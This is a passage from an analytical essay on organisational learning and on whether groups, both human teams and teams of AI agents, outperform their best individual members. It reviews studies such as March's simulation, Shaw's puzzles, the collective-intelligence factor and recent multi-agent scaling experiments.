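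The pattern is not enough to establish that explanation. A credit union for the workers of one factory will shrink when the factory does, however flexible its managers are, and an older credit union is more likely to have been through this. To show inflexibility, a study would have to record what ageing credit unions tried to change and how long it took them. There is better evidence that size matters. Goddard, McKillop and Wilson (2008), in *Consolidation in the US Credit Union Sector*, found that larger and more profitable credit unions were less likely to disappear between 2001 and 2006. They also found that those with little room to grow were more likely to fail but less attractive to buyers. Studies that count every disappearance as a failure miss this difference.

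### March's model of how organisations learn

Survival records show when organisations get stuck but not how. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) uses a computer simulation to study one way this can happen. Exploitation means refining what an organisation already does, and exploration means trying things that may not work. Exploitation brings results sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that learns from its results tends to do more and more of it. Each improvement to the old method also makes an unpractised new one look worse by comparison, and an organisation can become so good at an inferior method that it never gives a better one a fair trial.

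In the simulation, reality consists of 30 facts, each of which is either 1 or −1. An organisation has 50 members, and each member believes 1, −1 or nothing (0) about each fact. The organisation also has a code, its official set of beliefs, which starts with no opinion on anything. Two kinds of learning then take place in every period:

- Members learn from the code. Where the code has an opinion and a member disagrees, the member adopts the code's view with probability p₁, the rate of socialisation.
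- The code learns from its best-informed members. It looks at the members who are right about more facts than it is, and tends to adopt the majority view among them. If those who disagree with the code on a fact outnumber the others in this group by k, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ. With p₂ at 0.5 and k at 3, for instance, that is 87.5 per cent.

No member of the organisation observes reality directly. Members learn from the organisation's code, meaning its accepted beliefs, and the code is revised to match the beliefs of its best members. Both steps pass on mistakes. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops, whether or not the shared beliefs are true.

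March ran each version 80 times. When members learned quickly from the code, they reached agreement sooner but ended up knowing less. The best results by far came when members learned slowly and the code learned fast, because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. Suppose the code is wrong about some fact and a few well-informed members are right. If p₁ is 0.9, nearly all of them will have adopted the error by the next period. If p₁ is 0.1, each will keep disagreeing for ten periods on average, which gives the code time to be corrected.

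A group that mixed fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average learning speed. The slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge, but the fast learners gained most from it. People who can choose how quickly to fit in will therefore prefer to do so quickly, leaving the organisation with fewer dissenters than it needs.

Staff turnover can supply the missing disagreement. March let members leave at random and replaced them with recruits whose beliefs were random. Recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, so turnover always lowered the average member's knowledge. But when socialisation was fast, moderate turnover improved the code, because a few newcomers were right about things that everyone else had wrong. When socialisation was slow, members already disagreed enough, so turnover only did harm.

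The case for turnover is strongest when the world changes. In March's model, each fact had a 2 per cent chance of reversing each period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell until it was no better than guessing, because fixed beliefs become less reliable as facts reverse. If a fixed belief is right with probability q, its advantage over a coin toss, q − ½, is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.02, or 0.96, each period, so half of the advantage is gone after 17 periods. When each member had a 10 per cent chance of leaving per period, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge indefinitely. The gain would be much smaller if the organisation hired people who already agreed with it, as many organisations do.

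March's model generously assumes that the organisation can tell which members know more than it does. A real organisation may promote those who agree with it, and then the code learns nothing. The model also leaves out knowledge that nobody can write down. When Calantone, Zhao and Miller added such knowledge in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (2006), along with members who learn directly from one another, they had to qualify some of March's conclusions. Losing staff does more harm when their skills are not in any manual. C. Lanier Benkard estimated in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) that each year Lockheed lost roughly 40 per cent of its experience in building the TriStar airliner, and suggested turnover as one reason.

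A further calculation by March shows how becoming more reliable can help an organisation survive but make it less likely to come first. In it, 100 rivals each perform at a level drawn from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Another organisation has learned to do better on average and more predictably, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It would beat a single rival 67 per cent of the time. Its chance of beating all 100 is only about 0.06 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if it had learned nothing, because the best of 100 rivals will usually have had a very good draw. But it is also very unlikely to come last. Where the worst performers fail, selection will favour the reliable organisations that Hannan and Freeman described, and these will rarely make the great discoveries.

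### Routines for changing

The main reply to inertia theory, which treats change as an interruption to routine, is that an organisation can have routines for changing. Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The art of continuous change*, studied computer firms between 1993 and 1995, when new products came out so fast that change was part of ordinary work. The more successful firms fixed responsibilities and priorities but left designers free to improvise. They ran many cheap experiments with possible future products and moved from one project to the next on a regular schedule. In such a firm, a new product need not make anyone less reliable. However, the comparison covers only a few firms, and replacing a product is a smaller step than replacing a firm's goals or its form of authority.

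David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen gave this idea its best-known form in *Dynamic Capabilities and Strategic Management* (1997). An ordinary capability lets a firm do something well, such as make cameras, while a dynamic capability lets it build new skills and recombine existing ones when its surroundings change quickly. Teece, Pisano and Shuen argued that dynamic capabilities lie in a firm's processes, and that its assets and history limit what it can do next. Rivals cannot simply buy these capabilities, because they depend on how a firm's people work together.

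Much of their evidence concerned ordinary capabilities. They cited David Garvin's study of 18 plants that made room air conditioners, in which quality depended on organisational routines and was unrelated to investment or automation. This is good evidence that organisations have skills beyond their equipment. But a plant can be excellent at making air conditioners and still be unable to adapt when people stop buying them.

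Critics also said the theory was circular. If we say that Fujifilm survived the end of film because it had dynamic capabilities, and our only evidence of these is that it survived, we have explained nothing. Kathleen Eisenhardt and Jeffrey Martin answered in *Dynamic Capabilities: What Are They?* (2000) that the term covers specific processes, such as developing products or forming alliances, which researchers can observe before they know how well the firm has done.

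Maurizio Zollo and Harbir Singh ran a test of this kind in *Deliberate Learning in Corporate Acquisitions* (2004). Absorbing another company is a major change that some banks go through repeatedly. Across 228 acquisitions, American banks that had written down their lessons in manuals and similar tools got better results, while experience alone made no difference. The finding isn't circular, because one can count manuals without knowing a bank's profits. However, well-run banks may be more likely to write manuals, so the manuals may explain only part of the better results.

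Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman proposed a structure that would let a company explore new businesses while exploiting its existing ones. Their "ambidextrous organisation" puts a new business in its own unit, with its own staff, processes and culture, while senior managers coordinate the old and new units. In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), they examined 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation. Of the 15 that used this structure, more than 90 per cent succeeded. A quarter of the attempts run through existing departments succeeded, and none of those that relied on cross-departmental or unsupported teams did. Companies switched to the ambidextrous structure partway through eight of the attempts, and results improved substantially in seven.

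The projects that were reorganised partway through are the better evidence, because each can be compared with its own past. But companies often reorganise a project when it is going badly, and some of these projects would have improved anyway. Senior managers may also give a separate unit and their own attention to projects that already look promising.

Kodak also had a separate digital division, but that did not save its film business. The argument that its senior managers failed to connect the two is again circular if we judge the connection by the result.

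Zi-Lin He and Poh-Kam Wong avoided this problem in *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2004) by measuring the two activities separately from performance. Among 206 manufacturing firms, sales grew faster in firms that were strong in both and more slowly in firms where one greatly outweighed the other. This supports March's view that organisations need a balance, but the survey covered only existing firms, so it left out any that had explored and gone bankrupt.

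Inertia theory and its critics partly concern different kinds of change. The evidence for routine change comes mostly from new products and repeated acquisitions, which firms can practise. Hannan and Freeman were more concerned with changes of purpose or authority, which an organisation may face only once and cannot practise.

### Surviving, doing better and improving faster

An organisation can survive a change without becoming better at anything. The newspaper and airline studies measured only whether organisations continued to exist. A weekly paper that becomes a daily and still exists 20 years later has survived the change, even if its reporting is worse. The eastern Roman state survived the seventh century by becoming poorer and simpler.

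There is much more evidence that organisations can get better at a task, which is different from remaking themselves. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the 1,024th about 10,700. Many industries show curves of this shape. But each 20 per cent saving takes twice as many additional aircraft as the one before, so the first takes one more aircraft and the one after the 1,024th takes another 1,024.

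An organisation that became better at improving would escape this slowdown. Its curve would steepen with experience, or each new product would start on a steeper curve than the last. Zollo and Singh's banks come closest, because writing down their lessons seems to have helped them carry out later changes. But they got better at one kind of change. Recursive self-improvement would require that writing one manual made a bank better at writing the next, which Zollo and Singh did not test.

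## Experiments on whether human groups outperform their best members

An organisation can get better at many tasks without ever finding an answer that its ablest member would have missed. Since the 1920s, psychologists have tested whether groups can outperform their best members, mostly by giving the same puzzles to small groups and to people working alone. Much depends on what they compare the group with. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes weak synergy, in which a group beats its average member, from strong synergy, in which it beats its best one. Weak synergy is common and easy to explain, while strong synergy is rarer and harder to distinguish from the effect of having more people.

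### What pooling alone can do

Four people are more likely to solve a puzzle than one, even if they never help each other. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, put this into a formula. Suppose that each member would solve a problem alone with probability p, and that everyone recognises a correct answer once somebody finds it. A group of n people then fails only if all n of them fail, so

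P(group succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each member has a 0.3 chance of solving a problem alone, a group of four succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76. If each member's chance is zero, the group's chance is also zero, however many members it has. Pooling therefore makes a group more reliable than its members but doesn't extend what they can do. In a very large group, it is easy to mistake this reliability for a new ability. If each person has a one-in-a-hundred chance of seeing the answer, a group of 500 will find it more than 99 per cent of the time, although whoever finds it could have done so alone.

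Marjorie Shaw's *A Comparison of Individuals and Small Groups in the Rational Solution of Complex Problems* (1932) was long the standard evidence that groups think better than individuals. Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. In two, travellers had to cross a river in a small boat without breaking certain rules. The third was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Lorge and Solomon compared Shaw's results with the pooling formula.

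| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Predicted by pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jealous husbands | 3 of 21 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

Pooling accounts for most of the groups' advantage on the husbands and the discs. The missionaries look like an exception, because three of the five groups solved the puzzle and none of the 21 individuals did. But p may still have been above zero. If it was 0.13, all 21 individuals would have failed about one time in 20, and a group of four would have succeeded 43 per cent of the time. With only five groups, the result is weak evidence against simple pooling. *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving* (Hoppe, 1962) reports that when Marquart repeated the comparison in 1955, real groups did no better on Shaw's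 problems than "nominal groups", which a researcher forms afterwards from people who worked alone.

Shaw thought that groups did better because their members caught each other's mistakes. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reports that, on two later problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected them was usually not the one who had proposed them. Error-catching also seems to explain why 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move of the husbands puzzle wrong while none of the groups did. But pooling predicts a similar result. If eight people in 21 get the move right, a group of four has an 85 per cent chance of containing at least one of them, and all five groups would get it right 45 per cent of the time. The formula already assumes that members can tell a good suggestion from a bad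 one. Shaw's observations show how groups do this, but not that they exceed what pooling allows.

### How a group can solve what no member can

In Lorge and Solomon's other model, a group can succeed even when none of its members could solve the puzzle alone (p = 0). They assumed that a puzzle has two stages and that some people can manage only one of them. In the husbands puzzle, the solver must first see that the boat, which holds three, should carry only one couple at a time, and then repeat the procedure. If half of a population can do only the first stage and half only the second, everyone working alone will fail. A random group of four will fail only if all its members are of the same type, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 2 × 0.5⁴, or 87.5 per cent.

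For the husbands puzzle, Lorge and Solomon assumed that 15 per cent of people could do both stages, 15 per cent only the first, 15 per cent only the second, and 55 per cent neither. This predicts that 61 per cent of groups will succeed, almost exactly what Shaw observed. In about 13 per cent of all groups, the members would solve the puzzle together although none could alone. Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to fit the result, so the match isn't a test of the model. But the model shows that ordinary people can do together what none of them could do alone, just by using each other's partial answers.

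Adding members does not always improve a group's performance. In *Twenty Questions* (1952), Donald Taylor and William Faust had individuals, pairs and groups of four play the guessing game of that name, with four problems a day for four days. Pairs and groups of four both needed fewer questions and less time than individuals. Groups of four failed less often than pairs, but otherwise did no better. Individuals used the least working time when Taylor and Faust added up the time of everyone involved. Hoppe adds that the groups of four needed about as many questions as the best individual of the day, who was a different person each day.

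### Process loss

Groups often fall short of even the pooling formula. The psychologist Ivan Steiner expressed this in 1972 as an equation:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss.

The French engineer Max Ringelmann had measured such a loss in the nineteenth century by having men pull on a rope. One man alone pulled with a force of about 85 kg, so seven should have managed 595 kg. They managed about 455 kg, a process loss of 140 kg. Some of this came from poor timing and some from slacking. In 1974, Alan Ingham and colleagues separated the two causes by blindfolding people and letting them believe that others were pulling behind them. People pulled less hard than when they thought they were alone, and poor timing could not explain the difference because nobody else was pulling.

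In thinking tasks, getting in each other's way matters more. People who brainstorm together forget or drop ideas while they wait for their turn to speak. In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block compared groups of four with nominal groups, whose members worked separately, and found that the nominal groups produced almost twice as many ideas, and better ones. Hoppe gave pairs a difficult logic puzzle and found that they did far worse than expected from pooling their abilities, because one partner tended to take over whether or not that partner was good at the puzzle.

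A group can also fail to accept a correct answer that one of its members has found. The University of Oregon lecture notes *Group Problem Solving* summarise decades of experiments on questions with right answers. On puzzles where the solution is obvious once somebody points it out, one correct member is usually enough. On other questions, a group tends to accept the right answer only if at least two members have it, and it listens to confident or important members, who are often not the best informed. If each of four members has a 30 per cent chance of finding the answer, the group's chance of success is 76 per cent when one correct member can persuade the rest, 35 per cent when it takes two, and 8 per cent when it takes three. A group that needs a clear majority therefore does much worse than one member working alone, whose chance is 30 per cent.

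Groups usually perform better than their average member but worse than their best. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, asked groups of four to work out a hidden rule from examples. An answer to this task is harder to check than a solution to a river-crossing puzzle. The groups rejected bad hypotheses as well as the best of four individuals did, but proposed correct ones only as well as the second best. Teams of AI agents show a similar pattern on tasks borrowed from this research, according to *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026).

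The worst losses occur when each member knows something different. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, every member of a group knew the facts in favour of one candidate, while the facts that made another candidate the better choice were scattered among them. The groups mostly talked about what everyone already knew and chose the wrong candidate. Li Lu and colleagues reviewed 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all knew everything. This is a serious weakness for organisations, which exist largely to combine scattered knowledge.

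### When groups do beat the best individual

The best laboratory evidence for strong synergy comes from a code-breaking game. The experimenter secretly assigns the letters A to J to the digits 0 to 9. On each turn, the players propose a sum in letters, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters. They then guess the value of one letter and learn whether they are right. The aim is to crack the whole code in as few turns as possible. A well-chosen sum saves many turns. For example, all ten letters add up to 45, so asking for their sum reveals the letters for 4 and 5.

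In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues tested 760 students, who worked alone or in groups of two to five. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns to solve the problems than the best of an equal number of individuals, and they proposed more complex sums. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

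*When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) found the same pattern with 90 other students. Groups of three took 6.7 turns on average, compared with 8.5 for the best of three individuals. Pairs took 8.87, the same as the better of two individuals. There were only ten groups of three, but two separate experiments gave the same result. Sixty per cent of individuals wasted at least one turn asking for a sum whose answer they could already work out, as did 53 per cent of pairs but only 20 per cent of groups of three. Groups of three could also make good use of a single member who was strong at mathematics, while pairs could not.

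Pooling whole solutions can't explain these results, because a group that simply adopted its best member's solution would do no better than the best of three individuals. Pooling ideas turn by turn probably can, since a different member may have the best idea on each of the game's many turns. Once somebody thinks of adding all ten letters, the others can see why it works and use the trick for the rest of the game. These conditions are close to ideal for a group because good ideas are easy to recognise, the experimenter corrects every wrong guess, and the players write everything down. *The more the merrier* suggests that larger groups may do worse than smaller ones on complex problems where nobody can easily demonstrate the right answer.

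### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave 40 groups of three tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, then repeated the study with 152 groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.28 in the first study. A single factor, which they called c, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores in the first study and 44 per cent in the second.

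A group's c score also predicted how well it later played draughts against a computer (a correlation of 0.52), while its members' intelligence hardly predicted this. Across both studies, c correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and it was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

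The figure of 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because with five tasks the strongest factor must account for at least 20 per cent of the variation even if the tasks are uncorrelated. If every pair of tasks has a correlation of r, the factor's share is (1 + 4r)/5, which is 42 per cent when r = 0.28. The claim therefore depends on that modest correlation and on what causes it.

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that c explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some groups had simply not tried. An invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose that the tasks are completely unrelated among groups that make an effort, but that one group in ten gives up and scores two standard deviations lower on everything. The correlation between any two tasks is then

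(0.1 × 0.9 × 2²) / (1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 2²) = 0.36 / 1.36 ≈ 0.26,

nearly as high as the one in the first study. Credé and Howardson's other suspicion was that the data were nested, meaning that the groups came from clusters whose members resemble each other, which can also inflate correlations.

Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data do not support treating members' effort and ability as statistical artefacts. Whether effort is an artefact depends on what the measurement is for. An employer who wants to predict which teams will do well should care about effort. But if a group does well because its members try hard, that does not show that the group thinks differently from its members.

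Later evidence on c is divided according to who did the research. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for c. How well members worked together was about twice as important as their individual skill in predicting c, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the researchers worked. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce c had succeeded, while every independent attempt had wholly or partly failed. In independent studies by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, members' average IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups, according to *High-performing teams*.

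Rowe and colleagues also estimated how well c predicts performance on tasks outside the test. Across 857 groups the correlation was 0.26, with a 95 per cent range from 0.10 to 0.40, so c explained about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. In the studies that measured IQ, the members' average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06 with performance. But earlier reviews of group performance had put that correlation at 0.28, so individual intelligence may matter more than the studies of c suggest. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), who support the idea of c, later concluded in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* that the same 22 studies fit a model with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning.

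The dispute over whether c is real matters less here because a c score compares groups with other groups, not with their own members. If c is real, some teams are better than others across a range of tasks, but even the highest-scoring team might do no better than its best member would have done alone.

### Larger groups

Laboratory groups rarely have more than six members, but in 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Each side had about a day for each move. Four young players recommended moves on a website, anyone could argue about them on a public forum, and the team played the move with the most votes. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, but said he had never put so much effort into a game.

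Votes alone would probably not have achieved this. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov had beaten an online crowd in 32 moves, in a much faster game with less discussion. Against Kasparov, the World had an organiser, Irina Krush, who was 15 and one of its four advisers. She gathered the best analysis from the forum, strong grandmasters and chess programs, and the voters followed her advice for about 40 moves. But the World too suffered from process loss late in the game, when her analysis of a critical position did not reach the voters in time and they chose an inferior move.

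The World team certainly played far better than its average voter, and probably better than Krush could have played alone. It is less clear that it outplayed its best contributors, who included grandmasters using computers. The team lost, and one game is too little evidence to tell.

Science provides much more data. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They measured whether later work cites a paper instead of the work it built on, or together with it. For any paper, let i be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only its references. Its disruption score is

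D = (i − j) / (i + j + k).

A D score near 1 means the paper replaced what came before, and a score near −1 means it built on existing work. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite only its references and 20 cite both, D is 0.4.

Wu, Wang and Evans found that as teams grew from one member to 50, disruptiveness fell by about 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Large teams tended to develop recent, popular ideas, while small ones drew more on older and less popular work. The pattern largely held when they compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes, so unconventional people's preference for small teams doesn't fully explain it.

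Large teams may still take on different problems from small ones. Detecting gravitational waves, for example, requires a large team, and a project that needs hundreds of people usually has to start from an idea that many already accept. The score is also sensitive to the length of a paper's reference list. A longer list gives later authors more chances to cite one of the references, which raises j and lowers D. Alexander Petersen and colleagues have argued that correcting for this changes the relation with team size. With or without the correction, there is little sign here that adding people to a team makes it more likely to produce a radically new idea.

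### Judged by the three tests of novelty

The World's chess passes the mildest test, doing something no member could do alone, if "member" means the typical voter. A stricter test is whether a group can beat its best member when that member has unlimited time, and none of the experiments tried this. Groups solved the letter code in fewer turns, but a patient person could eventually find every letter. Taylor and Faust found that individuals used less working time per problem, which also suggests that extra hours could replace some of the extra people.

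Pooling by stages is the most promising mechanism for problems that nobody can divide up beforehand. Someone who hasn't solved the husbands puzzle can't list its stages, and the person who does the second stage has to understand the first. So in principle, a group whose members each see part of the answer passes this test. But people have been solving river-crossing puzzles on their own since the Middle Ages, so the groups found nothing that one person couldn't find alone.

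In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on a blog whether a large group could solve a problem that does not split naturally into subtasks, and proposed finding a new proof of a known theorem in combinatorics. About 27 people wrote some 800 comments, and after 37 days Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. The proof turned out to be correct, and the group had also proved a more general result. This is good evidence that a group can work together on such a problem, but it doesn't show that the group did better than its best members could have done alone. The participants included Gowers and Terence Tao, both winners of the Fields Medal, and either might have found the proof alone with more time.

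The experiments provide the least evidence on whether groups improve their own thinking. Shaw's results hint that they might, since two of the five groups solved all three puzzles and two solved none. If success on one puzzle had no bearing on the next, only about one of the five would have done either. Lorge and Solomon suggested that groups may carry over lessons from one problem to the next better than individuals do, but the same pattern would appear if some groups were simply abler than others. Meslec and colleagues found that groups were most likely to beat their best member when they learned, by analogy, to identify that person and build on his or her answer, but the experimenters supplied this better way of thinking.

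### From an hour in the laboratory to decades

Wiley and Jensen's sessions lasted less than an hour, and Woolley's lasted up to five hours. Three people working for five hours put in 15 hours of labour, while an organisation with 100 staff puts in about nine million over 50 years. The organisation can also choose its members, train them, keep records and drop procedures that fail. Laboratory groups are mostly strangers who have no time to do any of this, so their process losses may be unusually high. But they also lack the office politics and fear of superiors that can stop people in real organisations from pointing out mistakes.

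Groups that stay together for months seem to perform better. In 1989 Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black reported on 222 student teams that had worked together for most of a term and took tests that counted towards their grades. Ninety-seven per cent of the teams scored higher than their best member. Scott Tindale and James Larson replied that this need not involve any new thinking. If three students each know the answers to 70 per cent of the questions, and their mistakes are unrelated, a simple majority vote will get 78 per cent right. The team outscores all its members, even though at least two of them already knew each answer it got right.

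The benefit of familiarity may reverse over several years. In *The Effects of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Performance* (1982), Ralph Katz studied 50 research and development teams at a large American company. Performance rose during the first year or two that members worked together, but was clearly lower in teams that had been together for five years or more. Those teams also talked less with colleagues elsewhere in the company and with outside experts. Katz compared different teams at one time rather than following the same teams as they aged, so the oldest teams may have performed worse because the company gave them duller projects. But March's model of organisational learning predicts this pattern for a group that has stopped hearing from people who disagree with it.

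## Evidence from teams of AI agents

Ralph Katz had to compare different research teams because nobody can run the same team of people twice under two sets of rules. Researchers can do this with AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, searching the web, running code or sending messages. They can make a hundred identical copies of an agent, put them under a manager or let them talk freely, and change nothing else. They can also give a single agent as much computing power as a whole team.

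The drawback of copies is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested teams of up to 30 agents. When the agents made rough numerical estimates, errors that all copies of a model shared accounted for about 87 per cent of the squared error. Averaging n copies reduces only the rest, so the share of squared error that remains is

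0.87 + 0.13/n.

For 30 copies that is 0.874, no better than averaging 1.14 estimators with unrelated errors. On questions with a right answer, larger teams were 5 to 20 percentage points more likely to contain at least one correct agent, but voting captured almost none of this gain, a clear case of process loss. Copies also react alike. In the road-choice experiment of *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents given the same warning kept avoiding the road that had been emptier, despite long journeys on the other.

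### Tasks that split and tasks that do not

The broadest controlled comparison is in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked either alone or in one of four kinds of team: agents that worked separately and combined their output, agents that debated, agents that reported to a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. The 260 combinations used matched prompts, tools and computing budgets. The table gives the single agent's success rate and how much the best and worst kinds of team changed it, as a percentage of that rate.

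| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computing | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one could read the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the effects on its operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. Crafting has to be done in order, because each step changes what the next one should be. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team of three had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that every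 agent could already see, so only the third did necessary work.

Messages between agents also use up the token budget (a token is a word or part of one). Kim and colleagues estimated that the number of turns grew with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a team more than tripled the turns. Their budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, which left little for reasoning after the agents had exchanged messages.

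Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on an estimated effect of team size that could be zero or negative. The table also suggests that teams don't always help much when single agents do badly. Single agents did equally badly at financial analysis and command-line work, but teams greatly improved results only in financial analysis.

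Later studies have mostly been less favourable to teams. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams equal budgets for thinking on questions that require several linked facts, and single agents did as well as teams or better. Their explanation is that a message cannot contain more about the answer than its sender had already read. If one agent can see all the evidence and use it well, passing it through messages can lose information but cannot add any. By the same argument, teams should catch up when there is too much material for one agent to use properly.

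Many reported successes came from unequal comparisons. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single model's one attempt and a result from several independent attempts was also available. In 53 of the 123, the team's advantage disappeared when it was compared with the repeated attempts. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own tests, five agents debating for three rounds used as many tokens as about 22 separate attempts, because each agent also had to read what the others wrote. Six of the nine studies were already sceptical of teams, so the audit can't be used to estimate how often teams help in general.

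Communication helps a team most when its members know different things, but AI agents, like people, can fail to use this advantage. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents a version of the hidden-information problem that Stasser and Titus had given to human groups. Each agent saw the facts that favoured the wrong candidate and only a third of those that favoured the right one. After debating, the team chose correctly 18 per cent of the time, worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time. The agents used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and stronger models may share information better.

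### Teams against the same number of lone agents

The best evidence for teams comes from longer and harder tasks. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 tasks, including designing structures and writing formal proofs. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer could grade every attempt. Lone agents did not communicate with one another. Teams of ten shared an online forum and had no manager or assigned roles.

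On eight of the 12 tasks, the average team of ten scored higher than the best of ten lone agents, so the teams did more than pick the best of ten separate solutions. The gap was largest on Carleson Formalization, which involves writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. The average team scored 23.2 out of 100, while the best of 100 lone agents scored 19.0. A formal proof is built from many smaller results, so an agent that can start from another agent's work gets further in 12 hours than one that has to do everything itself.

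With 100 agents to use, ten separate teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on ten of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one, by 8 to 30 per cent. A simple formula shows why. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ × a(N),

where a(N) is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On one task, sorting the points of a network into classes, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives 81.7 for the best of 100 agents and 92.1 for the best of ten teams. Agents in a team raise each other's scores, and running several teams gives several chances of an unusually good result. One huge team gets only one chance.

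Size itself also did some harm, as a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64 on all four tasks. Agents copied one another quickly, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. In March's simulation, too, when members adopt the shared view too fast, nobody is left to correct it. But Wang and colleagues ran large teams only one to five times at each size. The forum's index also showed those teams only new and unread posts, so better software might improve their scores.

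Adding a manager made results worse. When one agent assigned all the work and the others could not talk to each other, teams did worse than lone agents on three tasks at every budget. Yet Kim and colleagues got their best results in financial analysis with a coordinator, probably because that work can be divided in advance, whereas on the three tasks the agents had to discover what was worth doing and learned of each other's discoveries only when the manager passed them on.

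Wang and colleagues also provide a rare test of whether giving one agent more time can replace adding a second agent. On the network task, doubling a lone agent's time from six to 12 hours raised its average score by only 0.7 points. Two agents working together for six hours used the same total time and gained 5.4 points. This is direct evidence that a group's advantage can come from more than extra working hours, though it covers only one task and one model, and 12 hours is far from unlimited time.

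### When the group drops an aim that its members hold

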